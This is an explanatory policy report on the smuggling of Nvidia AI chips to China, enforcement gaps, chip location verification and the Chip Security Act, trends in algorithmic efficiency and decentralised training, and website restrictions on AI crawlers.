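Hardly any of the 282,000 H100-equivalents are backed by a conviction. The closest case is Operation Gatekeeper, a federal investigation based in Texas. According to the Justice Department's December 2025 press release, *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Alan Hao Hsu and his Houston company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. Court documents state that Hsu and others exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. The government seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash. Hsu faced up to ten years in prison. Prosecutors also charged two other men, who are presumed innocent unless convicted.

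The $160 million includes failed attempts. Based on the plea agreement, Epoch AI counts only 1,776 H100s from this case as having reached China. At about $30,000 each, they would be worth $53 million, a third of the $160 million.

The Supermicro-linked case is far larger and less settled. China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026) reports that in March 2026 prosecutors charged three people associated with the company, including a co-founder, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of servers. The scheme allegedly began around October 2023. One of them, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls. The co-founder denies the charges, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. Sun's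 plea is strong evidence that a conspiracy existed, but it does not establish the co-founder's guilt or how many servers reached China. Prosecutors expressly say that $510 million of servers did, but that figure covers only April and May 2025. They also allege that most of the servers the buyer ordered went on to China, so Epoch AI assumed that at least half did.

In a separate case, also unproven, federal agents arrested the owner of a California technology company and accused him of helping to smuggle more than $300 million of servers, according to Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*.

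Nobody has publicly charged Megaspeed. On 1 December 2026, Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) listed no charges or court filings. Associated Press' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026) describes a criminal investigation by the Commerce and Justice Departments, and a Singaporean investigation into alleged false declarations about server purchases. The suspicion rests partly on a gap between the at least 136,000 Nvidia processors Megaspeed had imported and the equivalent of about 86,000 that Nvidia's inspectors catalogued at its sites. The missing processors, roughly 50,000, may be in China, in a warehouse or with another lawful owner.

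Public trade records show much less. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, or 0.5% of the value of the alleged Supermicro scheme. Chinese government records also showed that universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips, for $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. These purchases show that buyers with ties to the Chinese state could still get small numbers of chips more than two years after the 2023 rules. C4ADS says its findings are almost certainly an undercount because it included only chips that the documents named.

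### Which checks failed

Sellers were supposed to catch these sales by checking the goods, the destination, the end user and the end use. In Operation Gatekeeper, the first three checks were weak because they relied on the exporter's own statements. Hsu and others falsified paperwork about both the goods and their recipients. In the Supermicro-linked case, prosecutors allege that the declared buyer was not the real end user. The declared buyer could not store or use as many servers as it ordered, and a seller who noticed that should have asked why.

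Checks after the sale have a mixed record. One $120 million order in Epoch AI's list was large enough to trigger an on-site inspection by Nvidia staff, but Epoch AI still counts its 2,400 chips as smuggled. At Megaspeed, inspections did reveal a gap, but the American and Singaporean governments have done little about it in public. Officials from both visited the company's premises in 2025 and questioned one of its executives. Singapore did not find enough evidence to charge her but barred her from returning. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, told reporters that the chips never entered the country and that his government does not enforce American export controls.

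### What more enforcement could do

*Tracking AI Chips* (2026), by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), assesses ways to improve enforcement. Feldgoise told Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that enforcement cannot stop smuggling completely. The aim is to find and break up large rings so that fewer chips leak in future. The alleged cases fit that strategy because two of them account for nearly nine-tenths of the volume, but large schemes may be easier to notice. Reporters in China found many dealers who sold a few dozen chips at a time, and breaking up one ring would not shut them all down.

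BIS looks for diversion using trade and licensing data, intelligence reports, industry tips, companies' own disclosures and checks on buyers abroad. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the bureau's resources as extremely constrained and a crackdown on smuggling as almost impossible. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) contrasts the bureau's small funding with four federal cases since 2025 in which the chips took much the same route. The pace of the cases is consistent with a lack of resources. Hsu pleaded guilty five months after the last shipments in that case, but the Supermicro-linked scheme had allegedly run for almost two and a half years before prosecutors brought charges. Commerce officials began looking at Megaspeed in 2024. More investigators would probably shorten such delays, which matter because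 smuggled chips can be used as soon as they are installed.

Limited funding does not fully explain weak enforcement. For very little money, BIS can send a company an "is informed" letter, which formally notifies it that it needs a licence to supply a particular customer. *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Nvidia says it never received such a letter about Megaspeed and that it voluntarily stopped all sales to the company in June 2025. Commerce investigators had asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records the month before. If both accounts are right, the government suspected a major buyer for a year or more and did not use one of its simplest tools.

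Licensing policy may now matter as much as enforcement. The Associated Press reports that the Commerce Department has approved the sale of about 880,000 less advanced chips, including H200s, to Chinese buyers. If most of these sales go through, China will legally receive more American chips than the 466,000 that smugglers brought in during 2024 and 2025 combined, by Epoch AI's median estimate. Buyers who can get H200s legally also have less reason to buy smuggled ones.

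### Nvidia's position and the duties of suppliers

Nvidia used to play down the problem. Marketplace's *Why would the US location track AI chips* (2025) reports the company's position that building big data centres on stolen chips makes no technical or economic sense. That position is hard to maintain after later allegations that involve tens of thousands of chips in a single scheme. In a prepared statement to congressional committees on 1 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the company had complied with all applicable laws and that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. According to the Democratic congressman Gregory Meeks, Huang had agreed under oath by the end of the 11-hour closed interview that some Nvidia chips had gone to China. Meeks describes this as a concession about diversion in general, not about Megaspeed.

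Senators questioned Huang in public two days later. The Republican chairman, Tim Scott, asked whether companies could be trusted with sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

Nvidia had announced on 30 November that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in AI chips to use Fleet Intelligence, a free tool that lets customers show BIS auditors the identity and location of their chips. It also said it would continue to inspect customers' sites and would appoint a chief compliance officer. The tool covers just over 100,000 processors so far, probably about one percent of the world's AI compute at most. The new requirement should raise that figure, but it applies to customers who have agreed to cooperate, and a buyer who intends to divert chips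 has a strong incentive to tamper with the reports.

The controls also burden honest suppliers. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) quotes Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at an American reseller with a Malaysian base. Rudometkin supports safeguards and would adopt the tool if it helped customers get approval. But customers there who have already passed background checks now face another layer of compliance, and he worries that the rules could end up "vilifying an entire region".

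### Checking where a chip is

Location verification would let BIS learn that a chip has moved after the sale, which it cannot do from paperwork. The CSET researchers considered inspections in person, by mail and by video, inventory software, and several ways for a chip to report its position electronically. They judged each method by whether it is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based verification met all four criteria. The others fell short on security, and some also on accuracy or verifiability.

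Ping-based verification measures how long a signal takes to travel between a chip and a trusted server and back. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if t is the round-trip time in milliseconds, the chip can be no more than this far away:

maximum distance (km) = 200 × t ÷ 2

A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds is at most 500 kilometres away. Hong Kong is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. Congestion or an indirect cable route can delay a nearby chip's reply, but a distant chip's own reply cannot arrive sooner than the minimum time for its distance. A fast reply therefore shows that a chip is in the right region, while a slow or missing reply only gives investigators a reason to look further.

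The CSET team simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the cost of pings with that of physical inspections. Inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar in any of them. This result holds across a very wide range of assumptions, but it comes from a simulation, and the cheaper of two methods can still miss most smugglers. Feldgoise called the limitations of pings serious and recommended inspections as a supplement, especially for following up suspicious results. The added cost of evading the checks would deter some smugglers, but Feldgoise thinks it is impossible to know how many.

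The method also depends on the reply coming from the right chip. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel warn that someone with physical possession of a chip could compromise the secret keys that prove its identity. They propose recognising chips by their physical characteristics instead, and in small tests their method identified up to 100 percent of chips correctly. It is not yet known whether it would do as well across millions of chips.

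A deeper objection is that the location of chips reveals little about who uses them. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage and a Risk* points out that a processor in Singapore may serve an American company's customers or an intermediary with ties to China. This is a good reason not to rely on location alone, but checking it is still useful because a ping can show that a server has left Malaysia. The November 2026 rule deals separately with who may rent a server that stays there.

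### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The bill would require advanced chips to have security mechanisms before export and require exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership* from CSIS, a Washington think tank.

The effect would depend heavily on which methods the government accepted. As drafted, the bill allows facility inspections, company statements or ping-based signals, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). A company's statement about its own chips is little better than the paperwork that has already failed. The CSET researchers recommend that BIS accept any method that meets their four criteria, which for now would mean inspections or pings.

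The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, recalls Nvidia's representatives saying in technical discussions that of course they could do it. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment on Foster's account. Earlier research also suggests that tracking is feasible. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, concluded that checks based on signal delay could run purely in software and would be relatively cheap.

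Nvidia has also said that it wants no back doors, kill switches or spyware in its chips. In *The Chip Security Act*, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that the bill explicitly forbids such mechanisms. But the passage it quotes only bars anyone from reading the bill as requiring a mechanism that hinders how a chip works. That answers the charge that Congress is demanding a kill switch, but it does not stop a company from adding such a mechanism.

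The Chip Security Act was close to passage in early December 2026 but was not yet law. It was one of three export-control measures that lawmakers wanted to add to the annual defence bill over China's objections, as *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported in July. Tim Scott first endorsed the chip measures on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) calls this the last approval lawmakers needed to attach them. Another of the three, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, which would give smugglers a reason to keep carrying them. The Chip Security Act's mechanisms have to be in place before export, so they would do little to find chips already smuggled into China.

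## How far training can do with less computing power or scattered computers

Export controls limit how many chips a developer can get, but training methods keep improving, so developers can do more with the same chips. This weakens limits on the total amount of compute. Some groups have also trained single models on computers in different countries, linked only by ordinary internet connections, which weakens rules that depend on finding the compute in one place.

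### How fast training gets cheaper

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) reports that the cost of training a program to recognise the objects in a standard set of photographs with 93 percent accuracy fell from more than $1,000 in 2017 to $5 by 2021. It also reports that the computing for OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and that two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match the model for a tenth of the price.

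Hardware explains the smaller part of such savings. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) puts the hardware gain at about 1.3 times a year in work per dollar. A government can withhold some of this gain by controlling the newest chips, as the United States does with the B200, but it can't withhold a training method that is already published.

The best-known measurement of algorithmic efficiency comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and compared how well each predicted standard texts. They then fitted a formula in which a model's error falls as its parameters and training data increase, and in which each passing year has the same effect as adding more of both. On this measure, the compute needed for a fixed score halved about every eight months,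 with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. If the first model to reach a capability used C₀ FLOP and the halving time is h months, then after t months the same capability needs

C = C₀ × 2^(−t/h)

If the computing power needed for a given capability halves every eight months, it halves 4.5 times in three years. A capability that took 10^26 FLOP would then need about 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP, and the rental cost at the November 2026 price would fall from $205 million to $9 million. Across the confidence interval for the halving time, the reduced cost ranges from $1.4 million to $34 million.

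The figure is now mostly of historical interest because its data ends in 2023 and covers only pretraining. Developers have since made large gains by training models further after pretraining, especially to reason through problems step by step.

### Why the newer estimates disagree

Most newer estimates are higher. Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, gave a best guess of tenfold a year in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), with an 80 percent chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives an estimate of sixfold from a statistical model. Its rougher estimate, taken directly from pairs of models, has a median of about tenfold and a range from twofold to 400-fold.

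The highest well-known figures are in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. The author tracked how the smallest amount of training compute used to reach each of a series of test scores fell between 2023 and 2025. The median fall was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold.

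Others still find slow progress. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, holds model size and data fixed and finds a 1.6-fold gain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold. For a forecast in October 2026, Tadepalli pooled four estimates and got about 2.5-fold, close to the 2024 figure.

The choice of rate matters a lot because the differences compound every year. The table applies each rate to a capability that initially requires 10^26 FLOP and keeps the rental price fixed.

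| Yearly fall in compute needed | Source | FLOP needed after three years | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | Gundlach | 2.4 × 10^25 | $50 million |
| 2.8-fold (halving every eight months) | Ho and colleagues | 4.4 × 10^24 | $9 million |
| 6-fold | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 4.6 × 10^23 | $950,000 |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI | 1 × 10^23 | $205,000 |
| 16-fold | MIRI, median | 2.4 × 10^22 | $50,000 |
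| 60-fold | MIRI, weighted average | 4.6 × 10^20 | $950 |

The bottom row is hard to believe as a three-year forecast, and the MIRI method is very sensitive to individual models. At single test scores, its rates ranged from about twofold to 30,000-fold a year. When the post appeared on the forum LessWrong as *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, a commenter objected that two models with unusually wasteful training had driven the result. The author removed both and got rates of 16-fold and 44-fold, and the commenter withdrew that objection. Other criticisms in the same exchange hold up better. Newer models are more likely to have been tuned to the tests or to have met the questions during training. Reasoning models also do more computing each time they answer, so their training compute understates the computing needed for a good answer.

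The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. MIRI measured how quickly followers catch up after someone else reaches a capability. Followers know the capability is achievable and can often learn from the leader's model, through distillation or from text the model wrote. A developer at the frontier has no better model to learn from, so its progress is probably slower. A rate of around threefold a year seems reasonable for a developer training from scratch, and tenfold for a follower with good models to copy. The faster rate is more relevant to a government that wants to keep a known capability away from small groups.

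Better data may also account for much of what researchers have recorded as better algorithms. Ho points out that GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If training had become ten times more efficient each year, the later model's training would be about a million times more efficient, yet the two designs are fairly similar. Developers have meanwhile spent heavily on filtering their training text and generating new examples.

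The benefit of better algorithms can also depend on computing power, which matters for chip controls. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and coauthors trained older and newer designs at several small scales and found that the newer designs' advantage grew with compute. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as its predecessor at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. For someone limited to 10^16 FLOP, a decade of better algorithms might have given a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain from better hardware. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports a similar pattern. In its experiments, methods that help at any scale gave a combined gain of up to 3.5-fold, while methods suited to large scale made small models worse.

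If this pattern holds, a developer with few chips gets much less out of published research than a developer with many. But the evidence comes from very small models. The largest experiments behind the *Origin* results used about 10^18 FLOP, and the estimates for realistic training runs extrapolate the trend by another five orders of magnitude. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also suggests that researchers may have found methods suited to large scale because they expected to have more compute every year. Researchers short of chips would have good reason to look for other kinds of improvement, and how many they would find can't be estimated from the historical record.

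### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that more people can reach a given capability. The performance effect is that anyone who keeps spending the same amount gets a better model.

In one illustration, a company with a huge budget is the first to develop a capability. As training becomes more efficient, a business with a moderate budget can train a model with the same capability, and eventually an academic group or an individual can too. By then the large company has applied the same efficiency improvements to its much larger budget and moved further ahead.

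The time this takes follows from the halving time. If a developer's compute stays fixed at 1/R of what the first run used, the capability comes within its reach after

delay in months = h × log₂(R)

A developer with a hundredth of the compute would wait 53 months at the 2024 rate. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, the halving time is 3.6 months and the wait is two years. By the same formula, a control that cut the developer's compute by another factor of ten would delay the capability by a further 27 months at the slower rate and 12 months at the faster one. So even a very severe cut delays any fixed capability by only a year or two, unless the government keeps tightening it.

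At the frontier the effect lasts longer because the leaders keep increasing their compute, by about fivefold a year for the largest models according to the *International AI Safety Report*. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) examined 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It used statistical regression to divide differences in their scores on a general knowledge and reasoning test among compute, methods that everyone shared, methods particular to one company, and features of the individual model. Compute explained 80 to 90 percent of the performance of the best models. Over the period, the top model's training compute grew almost 5,000-fold, while shared methods improved efficiency only 7.5-fold.

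Below the frontier, Mertens and colleagues found the opposite. Among ten major developers, the compute needed to reach a modest score fell by a factor of 50, and by nearly 8,000 when they included smaller developers. Two models from the same company could also differ more than 40-fold in efficiency. These results fit the two effects well, but they calculated compute as 6ND, which leaves out much of the reasoning training that has since become important. The share they attribute to compute might therefore be different for the models of late 2026.

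It is less certain that leaders can keep their advantage indefinitely. Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that a task can have a performance ceiling. Software could read handwritten digits with over 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, and after that bigger budgets barely improved accuracy while everyone else caught up. A brief from MIT IDE (2026), a research group on the digital economy at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, extends this to AI in general. Each additional dollar of training compute improves a model less than the one before, so "meek" models with modest budgets should gradually approach the best ones. This assumes that good methods spread. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) acknowledges that frontier companies may keep their best methods and data secret, which would slow convergence considerably. It still expects convergence in the long run, as long as some progress is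 shared. Eventual convergence may matter little to a government that needs an advantage for only a few years.

A lead over other developers is only partly reassuring when capabilities are dangerous, because a group that can train a model to help design a pathogen is a threat even if a large company has a far better model. Pilz and colleagues suggest that the leaders use their head start to discover such dangers and build defences, for example against cyberattacks. They admit that some applications favour the attacker, since even an excellent protein model might not find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one. They also note that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, took only about 10^20 FLOP to train. That much computing costs about $205 at the November price, far too little to be detected through any control on chips.

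### Whether a compute cap would stop new methods

Researchers need compute to invent better methods, so a strict enough limit might slow algorithmic progress. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, tested this idea on 36 pretraining innovations used in the open-weight models Llama 3, from Meta, and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, Barnett used the original publication to estimate the total FLOP of the experiments and the speed of the hardware.

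About half of the innovations would have been possible under a cap equal to the compute used to train the 2019 model GPT-2, and about half would have been possible with no more than eight H100s. A quarter needed almost no compute because they were faster ways to do the same mathematics and could be checked without training a whole model. The experiments in the original transformer paper used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which a single H100 could do in little more than a day.

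Barnett counted only published experiments, so the totals omit failed attempts, secret methods and much of the later work needed to confirm that a method still helps in large models. They also exclude everything after pretraining. But the researchers worked without a cap on computing power and could probably have used less. The FLOP used to develop a typical innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year, and on that trend it would reach 10^24 by 2028, using hardware equivalent to about 1,000 H100s. A cap that would not have slowed this research in 2020 might cause real delays by then.

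Barnett concludes that US export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival states. That seems right for inventing algorithms, since China has well over a million H100-equivalents. Controls on compute probably have more effect on who can put an algorithm to use once it has been invented. Eight modest chips were enough to develop the transformer, but if its advantage grows with scale, as the *Origin* experiments suggest, the people who benefited most were those who could later run it on thousands of chips.

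### How training over the internet works

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two practices that people often confuse. In distributed training, one company coordinates several of its own data centres, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. In decentralised training, many separate parties contribute computers, usually over the public internet. Both depend on reducing the amount of data the computers must exchange.

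In ordinary training, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and works on its own share of the data, and all the copies synchronise after every step. Data centres use very fast cables for this. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, would take 5,000 years to train this way over home internet connections, because the run would need about 235,000 synchronisations of about eight days each.

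In 2023 Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced DiLoCo, a training method that synchronises far less often. One round, with the compression added in later versions, works as follows.

1. Every participant starts with the same weights.
2. Each trains its copy alone for many steps, on its own portion of the data.
3. Each subtracts its new weights from the starting weights. The difference is its update.
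4. Each compresses the update and sends it to the others.
5. Everyone averages the updates and applies the result to the starting weights, so that all copies are identical again for the next round.

If θ stands for the starting weights, Δ₁ to Δ_R for the updates from R participants, and α for a number that sets the size of the change, the new shared weights are

θ_new = θ − α × (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_R) ÷ R

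Douillard and colleagues found that participants could work alone for up to 500 steps with only a small loss of quality, which cuts communication 500-fold. Compression reduces it further. In the run described in *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), participants sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 values in an update. They rounded each value to 2 bits and used another 12 bits to record its position. Each group of 4,096 values therefore took 64 × 14 = 896 bits instead of 4,096 × 32 = 131,072, a 146-fold saving. Each participant stored most of what it had left out and added it to its next update, so small but persistent changes were eventually sent.

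Copies of the model drift apart while they train separately, so averaging their updates improves the model less than one update computed on all the data. Epoch AI reports that going from one participant to eight has the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5. If each further eightfold increase reduces it by the same factor, 10,000 participants would need about six times the FLOP of a single data centre to produce an equally good model.

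Open participation also lets strangers send faulty updates or copy someone else's. In the Covenant run, software tested a sample of the updates in each round. It measured whether an update reduced the model's error, and whether it helped more on the data assigned to that participant than on other data. If it did not help more on the assigned data, the participant had probably not done the work and got a negative score. Participants earned rewards through a blockchain according to their scores.

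Some developers split the model so that each computer handles only a few of its layers. This suits consumer graphics cards, which have too little memory for a whole large model. It also means that no participant holds the complete weights.

### The public runs

Public decentralised pretraining runs have so far been small compared with frontier runs. The compute figures below, except the one for INTELLECT-1, come from the 6ND formula.

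| Run | Parameters | Training tokens | Participants | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Up to 14 sites at once, with 112 H100s | 6 × 10^22 |
| Consilience (Nous Research) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | Approved contributors only | 2.9 × 10^23 |
| Covenant-72B (Covenant AI) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | At most 20 per round, at least 70 in all | 4.8 × 10^23 |
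| Pluralis-8B (Pluralis Research) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 330 computers over 40 days | 2.6 × 10^22 |

Covenant-72B is the most impressive of these. Its participants trained for 20 minutes at a time and then needed only 70 seconds to synchronise, so their chips were busy about 94 percent of the time. The figure for INTELLECT-1, a model one-seventh the size, was 82 percent. Lidin and colleagues compared Covenant-72B with Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a conventional data centre on almost twice as many tokens. Covenant-72B scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6 for Meta's model, but it did worse on several tests of common sense, scoring 80.6 against 84.3 on one of them.

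The comparison shows that training over the internet does not necessarily ruin a large model. It is weaker evidence that such training is competitive with conventional training, because Llama 2 dates from 2023 and training data has improved a great deal since then. A conventional run with Covenant's data might have beaten both. The participants were also not hobbyists, since each had to supply at least eight B200s, which are among the chips the United States controls most tightly. At the November price for H100s, the whole run's compute would have cost about $1 million.

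Pluralis-8B comes closer to being a model trained by volunteers. *Agora* (2026) describes a training run that anyone could join, in which most of the 330 contributed computers used consumer graphics cards. The run was an engineering achievement, but about 19 H100s could have done the same amount of arithmetic in the same 40 days.

INTELLECT-2, also from Prime Intellect, used reinforcement learning to improve the reasoning of QwQ-32B, an existing open-weight model with 32 billion parameters. In this method, the model attempts a problem many times, software scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make the better ones more likely. More than 800 computers contributed. Generating the attempts takes most of the computing, and machines can do it separately, even with a slightly outdated copy of the model, so slow connections matter less than in pretraining. However, Kryś and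 colleagues cite later tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than QwQ-32B, though they could not tell whether decentralisation was the cause.

### How close decentralised training could come to the frontier

In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised training runs used about a thousandth of the computing power of frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4. It also found that the computing power used in decentralised runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends continued, decentralised training would catch up in about five and a half years.

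Epoch AI sees no technical obstacle to much larger decentralised training runs, but does not expect decentralised projects to gather enough chips this decade. Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers for medical research, is the largest project of this kind so far. At its peak it could in theory have supplied about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, similar to the compute used to train GPT-4. Bitcoin's network contains about $30 billion of equipment, and the same money spent on AI chips might support a training run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Epoch AI infers from these two cases that today's decentralised training networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold.

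Comparisons with Folding@home and Bitcoin make decentralised AI training look easier than it would be. Kryś and colleagues caution that Folding@home's raw speed does not translate directly to AI training, which requires much more communication between machines. Bitcoin attracted its equipment because miners earn money from it, and a decentralised AI project would need to offer owners more than they could get by renting out their chips.

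The runs since then show little sign of catching up quickly. Covenant-72B used eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 and came about 15 months later, so compute grew roughly fivefold a year, the same rate as at the frontier. Pluralis-8B, the newest, was smaller than either. A few runs can't establish a trend, but on these figures the gap with the frontier has stayed about the same.

Algorithmic progress could still bring powerful models within reach of such networks. A 10^26 FLOP training run uses about 200 times as much compute as Covenant-72B did. A network that stayed the size of Covenant's could match the capability of that larger run after about five years at the 2024 rate of progress, or a little over two years if progress were tenfold a year. The access effect therefore applies to volunteers as well as companies, and volunteers can benefit from it without catching up with the frontier.

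### Whether scattered training defeats chip controls

In late 2024 Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* argued that decentralised training could make rules based on amounts of compute unworkable. The essay called training on millions of home computers unlikely, and focused on governments that expect to find a large training run in a large building.

Kryś and colleagues warn that methods like DiLoCo make rules based on compute thresholds easier to evade, which suggests that a limit on any single cluster would not be enough on its own. Training runs could also become harder to stop. A government can order a company to shut down its data centre, but a network whose participants come and go may have no operator who can end the run. No project has reached that point yet. The Covenant participants exchanged updates through storage run by Cloudflare, an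 American company, and relied on a central validator to choose which updates to use.

Decentralised training is not a good argument against controls on the chips themselves. DiLoCo lets chips in different places train a model together while communicating less often, but the training still takes at least as many FLOP, and several times more with thousands of participants. A country that can't buy enough advanced chips for one large data centre gains no chips by spreading the ones it has across ten cities. It could ask foreigners to contribute theirs, but the largest public network has drawn on about 160 B200s at a time, equivalent to fewer than 400 H100s. Kryś and colleagues likewise expect export controls to remain relevant for the foreseeable future, and point out that large companies can adopt any improvement in decentralised training.

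Decentralised training matters more for groups that lack money than for states that lack chips. It lets people who each own a few machines train a model together that none of them could afford alone. Covenant AI and Prime Intellect have both released their models' weights for anyone to download. Supporters see this as a counterweight to a handful of rich companies. It also complicates oversight for governments that want few developers to watch, because it adds new ones that train with well below the 10^25 FLOP at which the EU's presumption of systemic risk begins.

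## Restricting training data

Developers need text to train a model, whether they use one data centre or computers scattered across the world. Most of that text comes from the public web. Programs called crawlers follow links from page to page and save what they find. Common Crawl, a nonprofit, has stored hundreds of billions of pages this way since 2008 and lets anyone download them. Developers filter out duplicates and low-quality pages. Large companies also run their own crawlers, such as OpenAI's GPTBot, and add books, code and text that they buy or generate.

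### How owners restrict their data

The most common tool is robots.txt, a public file in which a website's owner lists the pages that crawlers should not visit. The owner can address all crawlers or name particular ones. The file is only a request, so a crawler's operator can ignore it. Terms of service can set more detailed conditions and may support a lawsuit, but most crawlers don't process them.

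Technical blocking is stronger because the site's server refuses to send the page. Since July 2025, Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, has blocked AI crawlers by default for new customers. Site owners can also put pages behind a login or paywall and sell licences to the contents. If someone has already copied the material, the owners can sue or ask whoever hosts a dataset to take it down.

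Owners of training data have a commercial reason to restrict it. *terms.txt* (2026) cites a study in which the Pew Research Center recorded the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 percent of visits when Google showed an AI-written summary, and in 15 percent when it did not. Pew doesn't claim that the summaries caused the difference, but a publisher that depends on visitors would worry about it.

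### How much of the web is closed to AI crawlers

In *Consent in Crisis* (2024), Longpre, Mahari and colleagues audited about 14,000 web domains that had supplied text to three widely used training datasets, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. One sample combined the 2,000 domains that contributed the most text to each dataset, which came to 3,950 after removing overlaps. Another contained 10,000 domains drawn at random from the ten million that all three datasets share. They used an internet archive to recover monthly copies of each site's robots.txt file and terms of service from January 2016 to April 2024.

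Restrictions rose sharply in mid-2023, just after OpenAI and Google published names that sites could use to block their AI crawlers. In a year, the share of tokens from sites that completely blocked at least one major AI organisation's crawler rose from about 1 percent to between 5 and 7 percent across the full datasets, and from under 3 percent to between 20 and 33 percent among the largest sources. The rise was largest among news sites, from 3 percent of their text to nearly 45 percent. Terms of service restricted far more text, roughly half of all tokens, though that estimate has a wide margin of error.

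The robots.txt figures overstate the restrictions on any single developer, because a site that barred only OpenAI counted as restricted even if everyone else could still crawl it. The breakdown for the largest sources of C4 shows how much restrictions varied between developers.

| Crawler's operator | Share of text fully closed to it, April 2024 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 25.9% |
| Anthropic | 13.3% |
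| Common Crawl | 13.3% |
| Google (AI training) | 9.8% |
| Cohere | 4.9% |
| Meta | 4.1% |
| Internet Archive | 3.2% |
| Google (search) | 1.0% |

Some of this variation was accidental. Site owners have to know each crawler's name to block it, and 4.5 percent of sites blocked names that Anthropic does not recognise but did not block its actual crawler.

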